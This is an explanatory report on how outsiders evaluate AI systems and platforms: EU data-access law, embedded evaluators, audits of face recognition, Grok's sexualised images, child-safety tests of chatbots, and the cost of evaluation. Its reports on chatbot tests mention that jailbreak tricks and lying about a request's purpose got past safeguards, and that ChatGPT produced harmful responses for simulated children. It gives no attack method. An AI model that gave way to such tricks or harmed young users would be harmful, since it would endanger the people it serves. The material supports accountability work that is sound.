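The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that does not depend on the company's goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) lists the risks these services must assess, including harm to children, mental health, elections and fundamental rights. Several of its authors work for the European Commission, which enforces the law.

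Article 40 of the act creates two routes to data:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation whom a national regulator has vetted |
| What they can get | Material that anyone can see on the service | Data needed to study risks to the EU, such as what individual users saw |
| Who handles the request | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
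| How long it takes | The company must act "without undue delay" | The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and a dispute with the company can add about a month |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs. Vetted researchers must also publish their results where anyone can read them free of charge. The company can object to a request for internal data if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

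A vetted researcher could therefore wait nearly five months for a final decision, which is tolerable for a university project but too slow for a news story. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend access to campaign groups and investigative journalists. They also cite a warning that large companies could use their market power to influence their auditors.

The route to public data is meant to be simpler, but applicants have to ask the company for the data. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, asked X for data to find accounts that promoted apps for making sexual images of people without their consent. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, saying the project had not shown a connection to the risks covered by the act. X had sent other applicants exactly the same text. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual employees, but got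 no answer.

X's reason looks weak, because the act explicitly covers gender-based violence. Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technical research, found it fairly easy to get data for the same project from Apple's and Google's app stores. Meta provided a tool but attached burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report the material AlgorithmWatch was looking for.

In December 2025, two years after opening its case, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh called the fine a positive but hesitant step after such long-running violations. The fine shows that the right can be enforced to some extent, but it doesn't give researchers the missing data, and a researcher with a one-year grant can't wait two years for a regulator to act.

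### ChatGPT comes under the act

The act was written with social networks and search engines in mind, and for its first years no chatbot fell under its strictest rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet rely on the new right.

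*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The duties that come with designation apply to that search function and include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data.

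Access to public data will probably help little, because conversations with ChatGPT are private. Access to internal data could help much more. A vetted researcher might ask for a random sample of conversations, with names removed, in which teenagers searched for information on eating disorders. The sample would show how often ChatGPT actually failed them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to provide it. The company could object on security grounds, and a regulator would have to weigh the users' privacy. The designation may also not cover conversations in which a teenager confides in ChatGPT without triggering a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions.

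Grok is a special case because its public replies appear on X, which the act already covers. Researchers can therefore argue that these replies count as public data.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

Hartmann and colleagues found that the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, gives researchers and civil society no right to data or models. A campaign group that suspects a hiring system of discrimination can complain to the authorities, but it can't use the act to demand the system's records.

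The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

In the safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models promise to give enough independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of their model on the market. Evaluators should also get the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. A developer does not have to provide this access if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment.

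The code also contains something close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Developers promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

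That is a stronger commitment than most companies make in their own policies. But developers choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves, and the promise seems to protect only those evaluators. It also concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A journalist who tests a chatbot for bias against Muslim job applicants would probably get neither the access nor the protection.

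### Bills in the United States

American states have concentrated on regulating developers. In August 2026, Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had enacted four of them. The review, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), found that none of the bills made researchers liable for anything or gave them a safe harbour.

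The review was about people who use AI models to test other systems, such as the researcher who lost an OpenAI account while studying a Samsung television, so it says less about people who test the models themselves. But its argument about incentives applies to both groups. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request or block the user, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the work was authorised. This is the review's inference, not a requirement of the bills.

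Connecticut's law comes closest to helping testers. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so an authorised test is not an attack. But the law does not stop a developer from treating the tester as an attacker.

Campaigners have approached both Congress and federal agencies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne wrote its own framework partly because the department had not given further guidance.

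### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also choose to give an evaluator access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

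OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay.

These are cooperative evaluations, and they differ from the other routes in almost every respect:

| | Safe harbour after the fact | Vetted access under Article 40 | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for four assessors |
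|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Evaluators choose themselves | A regulator vets applicants | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What can the evaluator see? | What any customer sees | The data that the regulator orders the company to share | Much of what an employee sees | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| Who can hold back information? | Nobody, though the rules may require notice before publication | The company can object before it shares the data | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

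Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the depth of METR's access but not its authority. Bank examiners can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't choose or remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there.

The extent of the redactions in practice will matter more than their description as "narrow". METR began its heavily redacted November study before Anthropic announced the new terms, so that study isn't a clean test of them. A good test would be whether readers can follow the reasoning behind the main conclusion of METR's next report.

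*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a legal safe harbour into agreements between developers and evaluators. The contract would specify which activities are protected and when the protection ends. This would protect evaluators from lawsuits over work they had agreed to do, and give them a reason to stay within the agreed methods. But an evaluator who noticed something alarming outside the scope would have to ask for permission to investigate it or lose protection.

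Independence is also harder to judge when so few people have the necessary skills. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that banning everyone with past ties to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable. This is probably right, because many of the people who understand these systems learned by building them. Such ties are still a reason for evaluators to publish their staff's past jobs and shareholdings, so that readers can judge for themselves.

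### Choosing between the routes

The argument for safe harbours is that they let thousands of outsiders look for problems that a company's own staff have missed, while the company gives up only the ability to punish people who follow its rules. The testers can study whatever worries them, including questions the company would prefer to avoid. But a safe harbour gives them no new information, so they still see only the system's outputs and can't find out how often a failure happens to real users.

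Article 40 is the only route that can provide that information and also has a regulator, rather than the company, decide on access to internal data. However, it is slow and covers only the largest services, of which ChatGPT is so far the clearest example among chatbots. It also doesn't give researchers permission to attack a model, so someone who uses the data to identify a likely weakness may still break OpenAI's terms by testing it.

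Of these routes, only embedding lets evaluators examine unreleased models, internal test results and the monitoring of AI agents inside a company. Evaluating dangers that appear before a product reaches the public requires that access. However, the company chooses the evaluators and can decline to invite them back.

None of these arrangements would help a reporter check a claim that a developer had ignored a bad test result before releasing a model. A safe harbour would let the reporter test the released model, but not see the developer's result. Article 40 is for researchers studying risks to the EU, and a request could take months. An embedded evaluator might see the result, but could publish it only if the company did not treat it as confidential. The reporter would need a leak, or a regulator or court with the power to demand the result.

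## What happens after a report is published

Outside evaluators can't order a company to change anything, so their findings have an effect only if someone else acts on them. The developer may fix the fault. Customers may leave, as X says advertisers did after the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published research on hate speech there. Regulators may open a case, or lawyers may use the results in court. Often nothing changes, and most of the auditors surveyed in 2022 said they had experienced this.

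Even when a product improves after a report, it is hard to know whether the report was the reason, because companies update their products often and seldom explain why.

### Testing the same companies again

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the best attempt so far to measure the effect of publication. *Gender Shades* had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ as sellers of software that often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran that study's portraits of politicians through the three companies' current software. They also tested software from two companies the original study had not covered, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

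| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate, all faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

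All three named companies had released new versions. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women but were still higher for them than for any other group at every company. IBM's software got about one in six of them wrong. IBM had published an error rate of 3.5% because it counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Amazon and the ACLU had a similar argument about confidence thresholds.

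In 2018 Amazon and Kairos performed much as the named companies had a year earlier. Neither made mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but both made many on darker-skinned women. This is consistent with public criticism having pushed the named companies to improve while the others carried on as before.

This isn't proof, mainly because the 2017 figures are missing. Based on the published results, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women could have been 31% all along, which would make the case for an effect strong. It could also have fallen from 60% to 31% without any influence from *Gender Shades*, a larger drop than Microsoft's. There were also only five companies, and nobody had assigned them to the two groups at random.

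The dates suggest that publication mattered more for some companies than for others. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017. IBM released its new version 66 days later. It had probably started work before it heard about the study, because 66 days is very little time to build a new version and IBM had told the researchers that an update was on the way. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is direct evidence of influence, although a company under criticism also has a reason to look responsive.

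The re-test named Amazon in January 2019, and that October *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested it again with photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was now half a percentage point, compared with 19 points at Clarifai, a company that no earlier public audit had covered. The celebrity photographs differ from the politicians' portraits used earlier, so the measured fall in Amazon's gap is only approximate. But this was the second time in a row that the gap had fallen soon after critics named a company, which makes coincidence less likely. A proper experiment would test about 20 companies, publish the results for a randomly chosen half, and test them all again a year later.

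### Fixing only what the test covered

The celebrity test also helps address the worry that the companies had tuned their software to the politicians' portraits. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the portraits to any company, but the original paper explained how to assemble them, and IBM had built its own version. Microsoft's gap was only a quarter of a percentage point on the celebrities, so its improvement was not limited to those portraits.

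The improvement in guessing a person's sex did not extend to guessing their age. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were each about 29 percentage points less accurate at guessing age for darker-skinned women than for the group they did best on. Raji, Gebru and colleagues suggest that companies may improve their software only on the tasks that outsiders have publicly tested.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the companies fixed the original task. All the software was poor at guessing ages. Amazon's was right only 58% of the time, even with a margin of eight years. Nobody had measured the age gap before, so it could have been shrinking too. On the other tasks, such as recognising a smile, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were below ten points.

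A fix can also harm people who had nothing to do with the original fault. To make its training data more varied, IBM compiled a set of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to face recognition research.

### Official tests and police sales

Buolamwini took the findings to a US House committee in May 2019. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she said the updated products still did worst on women of colour, and asked for a halt to police adoption of face recognition until there were rules for it. She also warned that authoritarian governments could abuse even a system that worked perfectly.

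The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition software for years, but according to Raji and colleagues in *Outsider Oversight*, its regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after *Gender Shades* was published. That year NIST examined 189 programs and found that they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program.

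The order of events suggests that *Gender Shades* influenced NIST, though Raji, who had worked on the re-test, has a stake in that claim. NIST might have studied bias anyway, because civil rights groups and members of Congress were also asking about it by then. NIST's testing greatly extended what the public knew. *Gender Shades* had tested three companies' software, while NIST tested 189 programs and covered face matching, the task for which the police use the technology.

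In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States against racism and police violence, IBM withdrew from the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law.

The protests must explain the timing, because three competitors changed their policies in the same month, more than two years after *Gender Shades*. Amazon had resisted until then, answering the ACLU's 2018 test by arguing that outlawing technology because somebody might abuse it would make life worse. But the audits had given campaigners an argument before the protests began. Amazon shareholders had cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. Those letters did not stop the sales,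 but they may have made stopping them the obvious concession once the companies wanted to make one.

### What made X restrict Grok

X limited Grok's image tool twice in January 2026, before CCDH published its estimate that Grok had made three million sexualised images, so the publication of the estimate did not prompt either restriction. Most of the sequence below comes from reporting by Conger and colleagues at the New York Times.

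| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December | Elon Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 5 January | A woman posts a demand for the deletion of a sexualised picture of her |
| 8 January (9 January in some accounts) | X limits Grok's image-making to users who pay for premium features |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |
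| 22 January | CCDH and the New York Times publish their estimates |

CCDH's estimate can't have caused either restriction. Its sample even included images from 8 January, so CCDH was still collecting evidence when X imposed the first restriction.

X also had a commercial reason not to restrict the tool. On 6 January its head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Outside pressure is therefore the most likely reason for the restrictions. Victims had complained publicly, reporters had spread the story, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations before the estimates came out. The effects of the press reports and the investigations are hard to separate, because the reports helped officials learn about the problem and the officials could punish X. The company did not answer the Times's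 request for comment.

Other outside research could have contributed, since AI Forensics finished collecting its sample on 1 January, a week before the first limit. But Grok was posting the pictures in public, so people could see the problem without a random sample.

CCDH and the Times added estimates of the scale. A government that has seen 50 shocking pictures doesn't know whether they are rare accidents or most of what the tool produces. Lawyers could also use the estimates. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 over sexualised Grok images of children, and CCDH says Virginia is using its research. The source is Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises a CCDH announcement and gets the group's name slightly wrong.

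After the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. X had restricted the images that outsiders could see and count. This may have been a sensible place to start, because those images humiliated people publicly, but it means that a fall in the public count is weak evidence about private use.

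### Responses to the 2026 chatbot tests

After CCDH and CNN's March study of whether chatbots help teens plan violence, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they had already made improvements, though Meta did not specify its fix. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Character.AI replied that its platform carries prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional. That reply doesn't address the finding that its chatbots had encouraged violence, because a disclaimer doesn't stop a 13-year-old from acting on what a character suggests. Outsiders can't check the other companies' claims of improvement without new results on the same scenarios.

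Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in October CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, presented the findings to New York City Council in support of AI safety measures. He told the council that eight in ten chatbots had helped to plan attacks. By then the results were about ten months old and the companies had replaced some of the models, so council members who wanted to regulate the chatbots their constituents were using needed a new test.

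Common Sense Media published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on 8 October, and OpenAI disputed much of it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The closest thing to a re-test came in November, when CCDH published its own study of OpenAI's promises to protect children. Newsroom America reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and 82% when the testers used simple tricks to bypass its safeguards. In one case ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a supposed 13-year-old.

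CCDH had earlier found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses to its prompts. The fall to 41% is an improvement if CCDH used the same prompts and grading both times, but otherwise the two figures aren't comparable.

CCDH also found that ChatGPT almost never alerted parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. Two groups have now reported this failure, which makes it harder to dismiss. But OpenAI's explanation was that the accounts had not finished linking, and CCDH's test rules that out only if the testers confirmed that the link was active.

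Oregon sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. CCDH says that *Fake Friend*, an earlier study in which it posed as teenagers, is helping the state's case. This kind of evidence suits a claim that a company misled its customers, because the state can compare what the company promised with what the product did. A state that sues can also demand internal records, so the study may help to uncover what happened to real children, which CCDH could not have found out by itself.

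The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had a more direct route to lawmakers, since Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for its covert tests. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan is about to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee and plans to devote one of its first hearings in January to AI risks. Hassan said the threat was "no longer theoretical". When investigators visited the sites, however, they found roads in the wrong place in one case and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another, which gives some reason to doubt how good the attack plans were.

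Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so Anthropic may have lacked some details or been unable to reproduce the result. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. A hearing would be a good place to ask each company whether it has repeated the attack on its current model, how many times, and with what result.

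### A critic's method as an advertisement

A company can also use an audit for its own benefit. According to Raji and colleagues, Clearview AI used the method from the ACLU's audit of Amazon to claim that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups."

A system with a perfect score on that test could still make many mistakes. Suppose a company tried one photograph of each of the 535 members of Congress and got no false matches. By the rule of three, the system's true false-match rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 535, or about 0.6%. At that rate, 10,000 police searches would produce about 56 false matches, and perhaps more, because police photographs are often much worse than official portraits.

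In its boast, Clearview also left out the main complaint against it, which was about how it had collected images of people's faces. The ACLU opposed police use of the technology over civil liberties as well as accuracy. A company can respond to an accuracy test by improving its score, but that may make the surveillance more effective.

*Saving Face* warns lawmakers against treating such audits as certificates. Some American proposals would have let companies sell face recognition if it passed tests such as *Gender Shades*. A test of whether software can tell men from women cannot show whether the police should use it to follow people at a protest. Evaluators can make audits a little harder to misuse in this way by stating in the report what passing would not prove.

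### Whether to warn the developer first

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017, with the company names removed, 52 days before the New York Times published the results with names on 9 February 2018. IBM replied in time for Buolamwini to present its new figures alongside the study. Microsoft and Face++ did not release their updates until late June. A fixed publication date prevents such delays from holding up the results. If the researchers had waited for all three companies, customers would have gone more than four extra months without knowing about the errors, and the companies would have had less reason to hurry.

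Advance notice also lets the company point out mistakes. If it replies that parental alerts take several hours to switch on, for example, the testers can repeat that part of the study before publishing.

Jailbreaks justify a longer delay before publication than most faults because people could exploit them, and Transluce's disclosure policy reflects this. Nobody can exploit a finding that software misjudges darker-skinned women, so there is little reason to delay publishing it once the facts have been checked.

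When harm is already under way, delaying a report can allow much more of it. The Times cautiously estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. At that rate, Grok would have posted another six million if a researcher had given X 30 days' notice before publishing. X would have gained almost nothing from the notice, since the images were on its own site.

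GAO redacted its results, showing how testers can warn the public without revealing dangerous details. It ran the tests in the spring and dated its report 16 October, but the public did not see it until 18 November. The report includes the companies' replies, so they knew the findings at least a month before their customers did. GAO needed time to check whether the plans would work, but it could probably have announced much earlier that common tricks defeated the safeguards on all four platforms.

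Warning a company also carries risks for the tester. The company may threaten legal action, as AlgorithmWatch says Facebook did, or close the tester's accounts before the study is complete. Testers should therefore finish collecting their data before they contact the company. They can also give the company only half of the test inputs and keep the rest back. If the failure rate then drops from 40% to 5% on the inputs the company has seen but stays at 40% on the others, the company has fixed those examples without fixing the underlying fault.

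## What the work costs and who pays for it

An outside evaluator has to pay for model usage, people to design the tests and judge the answers, accounts and devices, and legal advice. Most of these costs recur whenever a company replaces its model. A single trial costs a few cents if it is one short question to a chatbot, but it can cost hundreds of dollars if an AI agent (a model that works through many steps and uses tools such as web search) spends hours trying to reproduce a research paper.

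### What recent tests have cost

Published figures mostly cover what researchers paid to use models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. *BABA-Bench* (2026) covers agents that act on behalf of patients. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs from a public leaderboard of coding agents, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for a wider range of tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cost the most because it ran nine models on nine sets of tasks.

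| Test | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physics problems (Chandra and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at each of 50 problems | $116 |
| The same physics problems | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt at each | $240 |
| Acting for patients (*BABA-Bench*) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 141 runs | About $200 |
| Coding tasks that include images (*EarlyEval*) | The most expensive of three models, one pass | More than $2,200 |
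| Reproducing 20 machine-learning papers (Hugging Face) | One agent, one attempt at each paper | About $9,500, including grading |
| Nine sets of agent tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | Nine models, 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |

The last total works out to $1.84 a run. A similar total of $46,000, which Hugging Face describes as an independent reproduction, is not separate evidence. It appears to come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which took its costs from the same leaderboard.

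The software around a model can affect the cost of testing it as much as the model does. On a test with 300 web tasks, one combination of model and browsing software scored 42% for $171, while another scored 40% for $1,577. A tester with little money will want the cheaper combination, but a poor choice of software can make a model look worse than it is. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better at reproducing scientific results inside Anthropic's own coding tool than inside the Princeton team's software.

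Most of these figures also cover only one attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that repeating the nine-model comparison eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeats matter because an agent can succeed by luck. On one customer service test, performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times. Chandra and colleagues ran their test once per agent to save time and money, and warn readers about the resulting uncertainty.

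Researchers can reduce the cost of testing by using fewer questions. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, a subset that needs a hundredth of the computing can rank models in nearly the same order as the full test. For agents, the known methods reduce the cost only to between about 30% and 50% of the original. Both savings apply to ranking models, not to measuring rare failures. A tester can learn from 100 well-chosen questions which of two models is better, but not whether either one fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

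*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the average price of running one well-known coding test has stayed roughly constant, although some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. It argues that these prices shut out academics and favour private firms with capital, such as Artificial Analysis. That is plausible for tests of agents, but much less so for tests of chatbots. At the prices Hugging Face gives for Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, a 200-token question and a 500-token answer would cost about four cents in total (a token is a short piece of text). At that rate, the 720 responses in CCDH and CNN's study of violent teenagers would have cost about $29.

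### An illustrative budget

The following budget is an invented example, not the accounts of a real group. It starts from the physics problems, which cost an average of $2.33 each with GPT-6 Astra, rounded up to $3. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. For one model and one risk, that costs

3,000 × $3 = $9,000

Testing ten models four times a year takes 40 such rounds, or $360,000, before anyone receives a salary.

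The result depends heavily on the price of a trial. GPT-6 Astra processed about 750,000 tokens per physics problem, a thousand times as many as in the short exchange above.

| Kind of trial | Cost per trial | 3,000 trials | Ten models, four times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short question to a chatbot | $0.04 | $120 | $4,800 |
| A physics problem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.75 | $2,250 | $90,000 |
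| A physics problem, GPT-6 Astra, rounded up | $3 | $9,000 | $360,000 |
| A physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.81 | $14,400 | $577,000 |
| Reproducing a research paper | $475 | $1.4 million | $57 million |

Nobody would pay $57 million to run the last of these tests, so outside evaluators have to run fewer trials of long tasks and draw weaker conclusions.

Exposing a common failure is far cheaper than showing that a failure is rare. If a chatbot gives harmful answers 40% of the time, about 370 independent trials, costing $1,110 at $3 each, are enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points. A small campaign group can therefore afford to show that a product is bad, but may lack the money for good evidence that another is safe.

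Expert labor usually costs more than running the models. The 50 physics problems came from 32 physicists, who co-wrote the paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. An evaluator who paid for one day per problem at $600 a day would spend $30,000, compared with $116 for GPT-6 Astra's attempts. The experts also had to check several of the model's answers that the team had initially marked wrong, and the errors turned out to be in the experts' own solutions.

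Automatic grading saves labour but still needs checking. On the Princeton test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% when graded automatically and 95.5% when graded by hand. In the study of Grok's images, the software flagged far too many cases. An evaluator who skips these checks may publish a number that the developer can easily refute.

A year's budget for testing ten models for one risk might look like this:

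| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 40 rounds at $9,000 | $360,000 |
| Grading | Software sorts the outputs, then a person spends two minutes on each, at $50 an hour | $200,000 |
| Design, analysis and writing | Three people at $150,000 each, including overheads | $450,000 |
| Accounts and devices | Five paid accounts on each of ten products at $20 a month, plus $8,000 for phones | $20,000 |
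| Legal advice and insurance | 100 hours at $400, plus a $10,000 insurance premium | $50,000 |
| Total | | $1,080,000 |

Model usage is a third of the total cost. If the trials were short questions to a chatbot, usage would be less than 1%, and the programme would cost about $725,000. Free access to models would therefore help groups that test agents a lot, but it would be little help to groups that test chatbots, which mainly need money for staff.

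Legal costs are the least predictable. A hundred hours of legal work might cover a review of the test plan and the report, but Media Matters spent millions of dollars fighting X. Accounts cost much less, unless a company closes them. Chandra and colleagues saved money with a subscription, paying $180 for a plan that let them run the Chinese model GLM 5.3 on two versions of their test, which would have cost $683 at API prices.

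These sums are small for a developer. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The whole illustrative programme, including salaries, would cost less than the AI two such researchers use in a year. OpenAI presumably runs its own models for much less than the list price, which an outside evaluator normally pays in full.

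### Where the money comes from

The Princeton leaderboard gets support from several sources. Its website lists two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, which was founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Three funds at Princeton also contributed, and OpenAI and Google provided API credits for testing their models. The website gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much the project depends on any one source.

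Credits are payment in kind, so the leaderboard is an outside evaluation of Anthropic's models but only partly one of OpenAI's and Google's. The results show little sign of favouritism. Anthropic's models came first in three of the nine tests and tied for first in a fourth, although the website does not thank Anthropic for any credits. Credits are more likely to affect which models a team can afford to include and how often it can repeat a test.

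Other evaluators rely on a different mixture:

- **Governments.** Taxes pay for the Government Accountability Office's covert tests. The US housing department's 1977 test of rental and estate agents cost about $306 per audit in the money of the time.
- **Foundations.** The 2022 study of outside oversight by Raji and colleagues had support from the Mozilla Foundation and the McGovern Foundation, among others.
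- **News organisations.** The cost of investigations such as the Wall Street Journal's and CNN's disappears into a newsroom's general budget.
- **Developers.** OpenAI gives money to Common Sense Media and has bought work from Epoch AI. Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge.
- **The evaluators themselves.** Reid Southen paid for each new Midjourney account after the company suspended the last one.

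The total cost of this work is hard to estimate because universities and newspapers seldom record how much of a salary went on testing AI. Academics published a little over 30 audits of online platforms in 2024. If each took two researchers half a year, at $100,000 a year per person, the audits cost about $3 million, a tenth of the $30 million a year that Meta promised its Oversight Board from 2024. This is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and it leaves out journalists, campaign groups and everyone who tests systems other than platforms.

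Funding for regular retesting seems especially hard to sustain. The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability. The latest results listed there are for models from 2025, which companies have since replaced several times. A grant for a research paper normally ends when the paper appears, but buyers and parents need results for the products on sale now.

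### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence on whether auditors' pay arrangements affect their findings comes from factories in India. From 1996 the state of Gujarat required many of its dirtiest plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

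Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
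- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the result.

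Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk.

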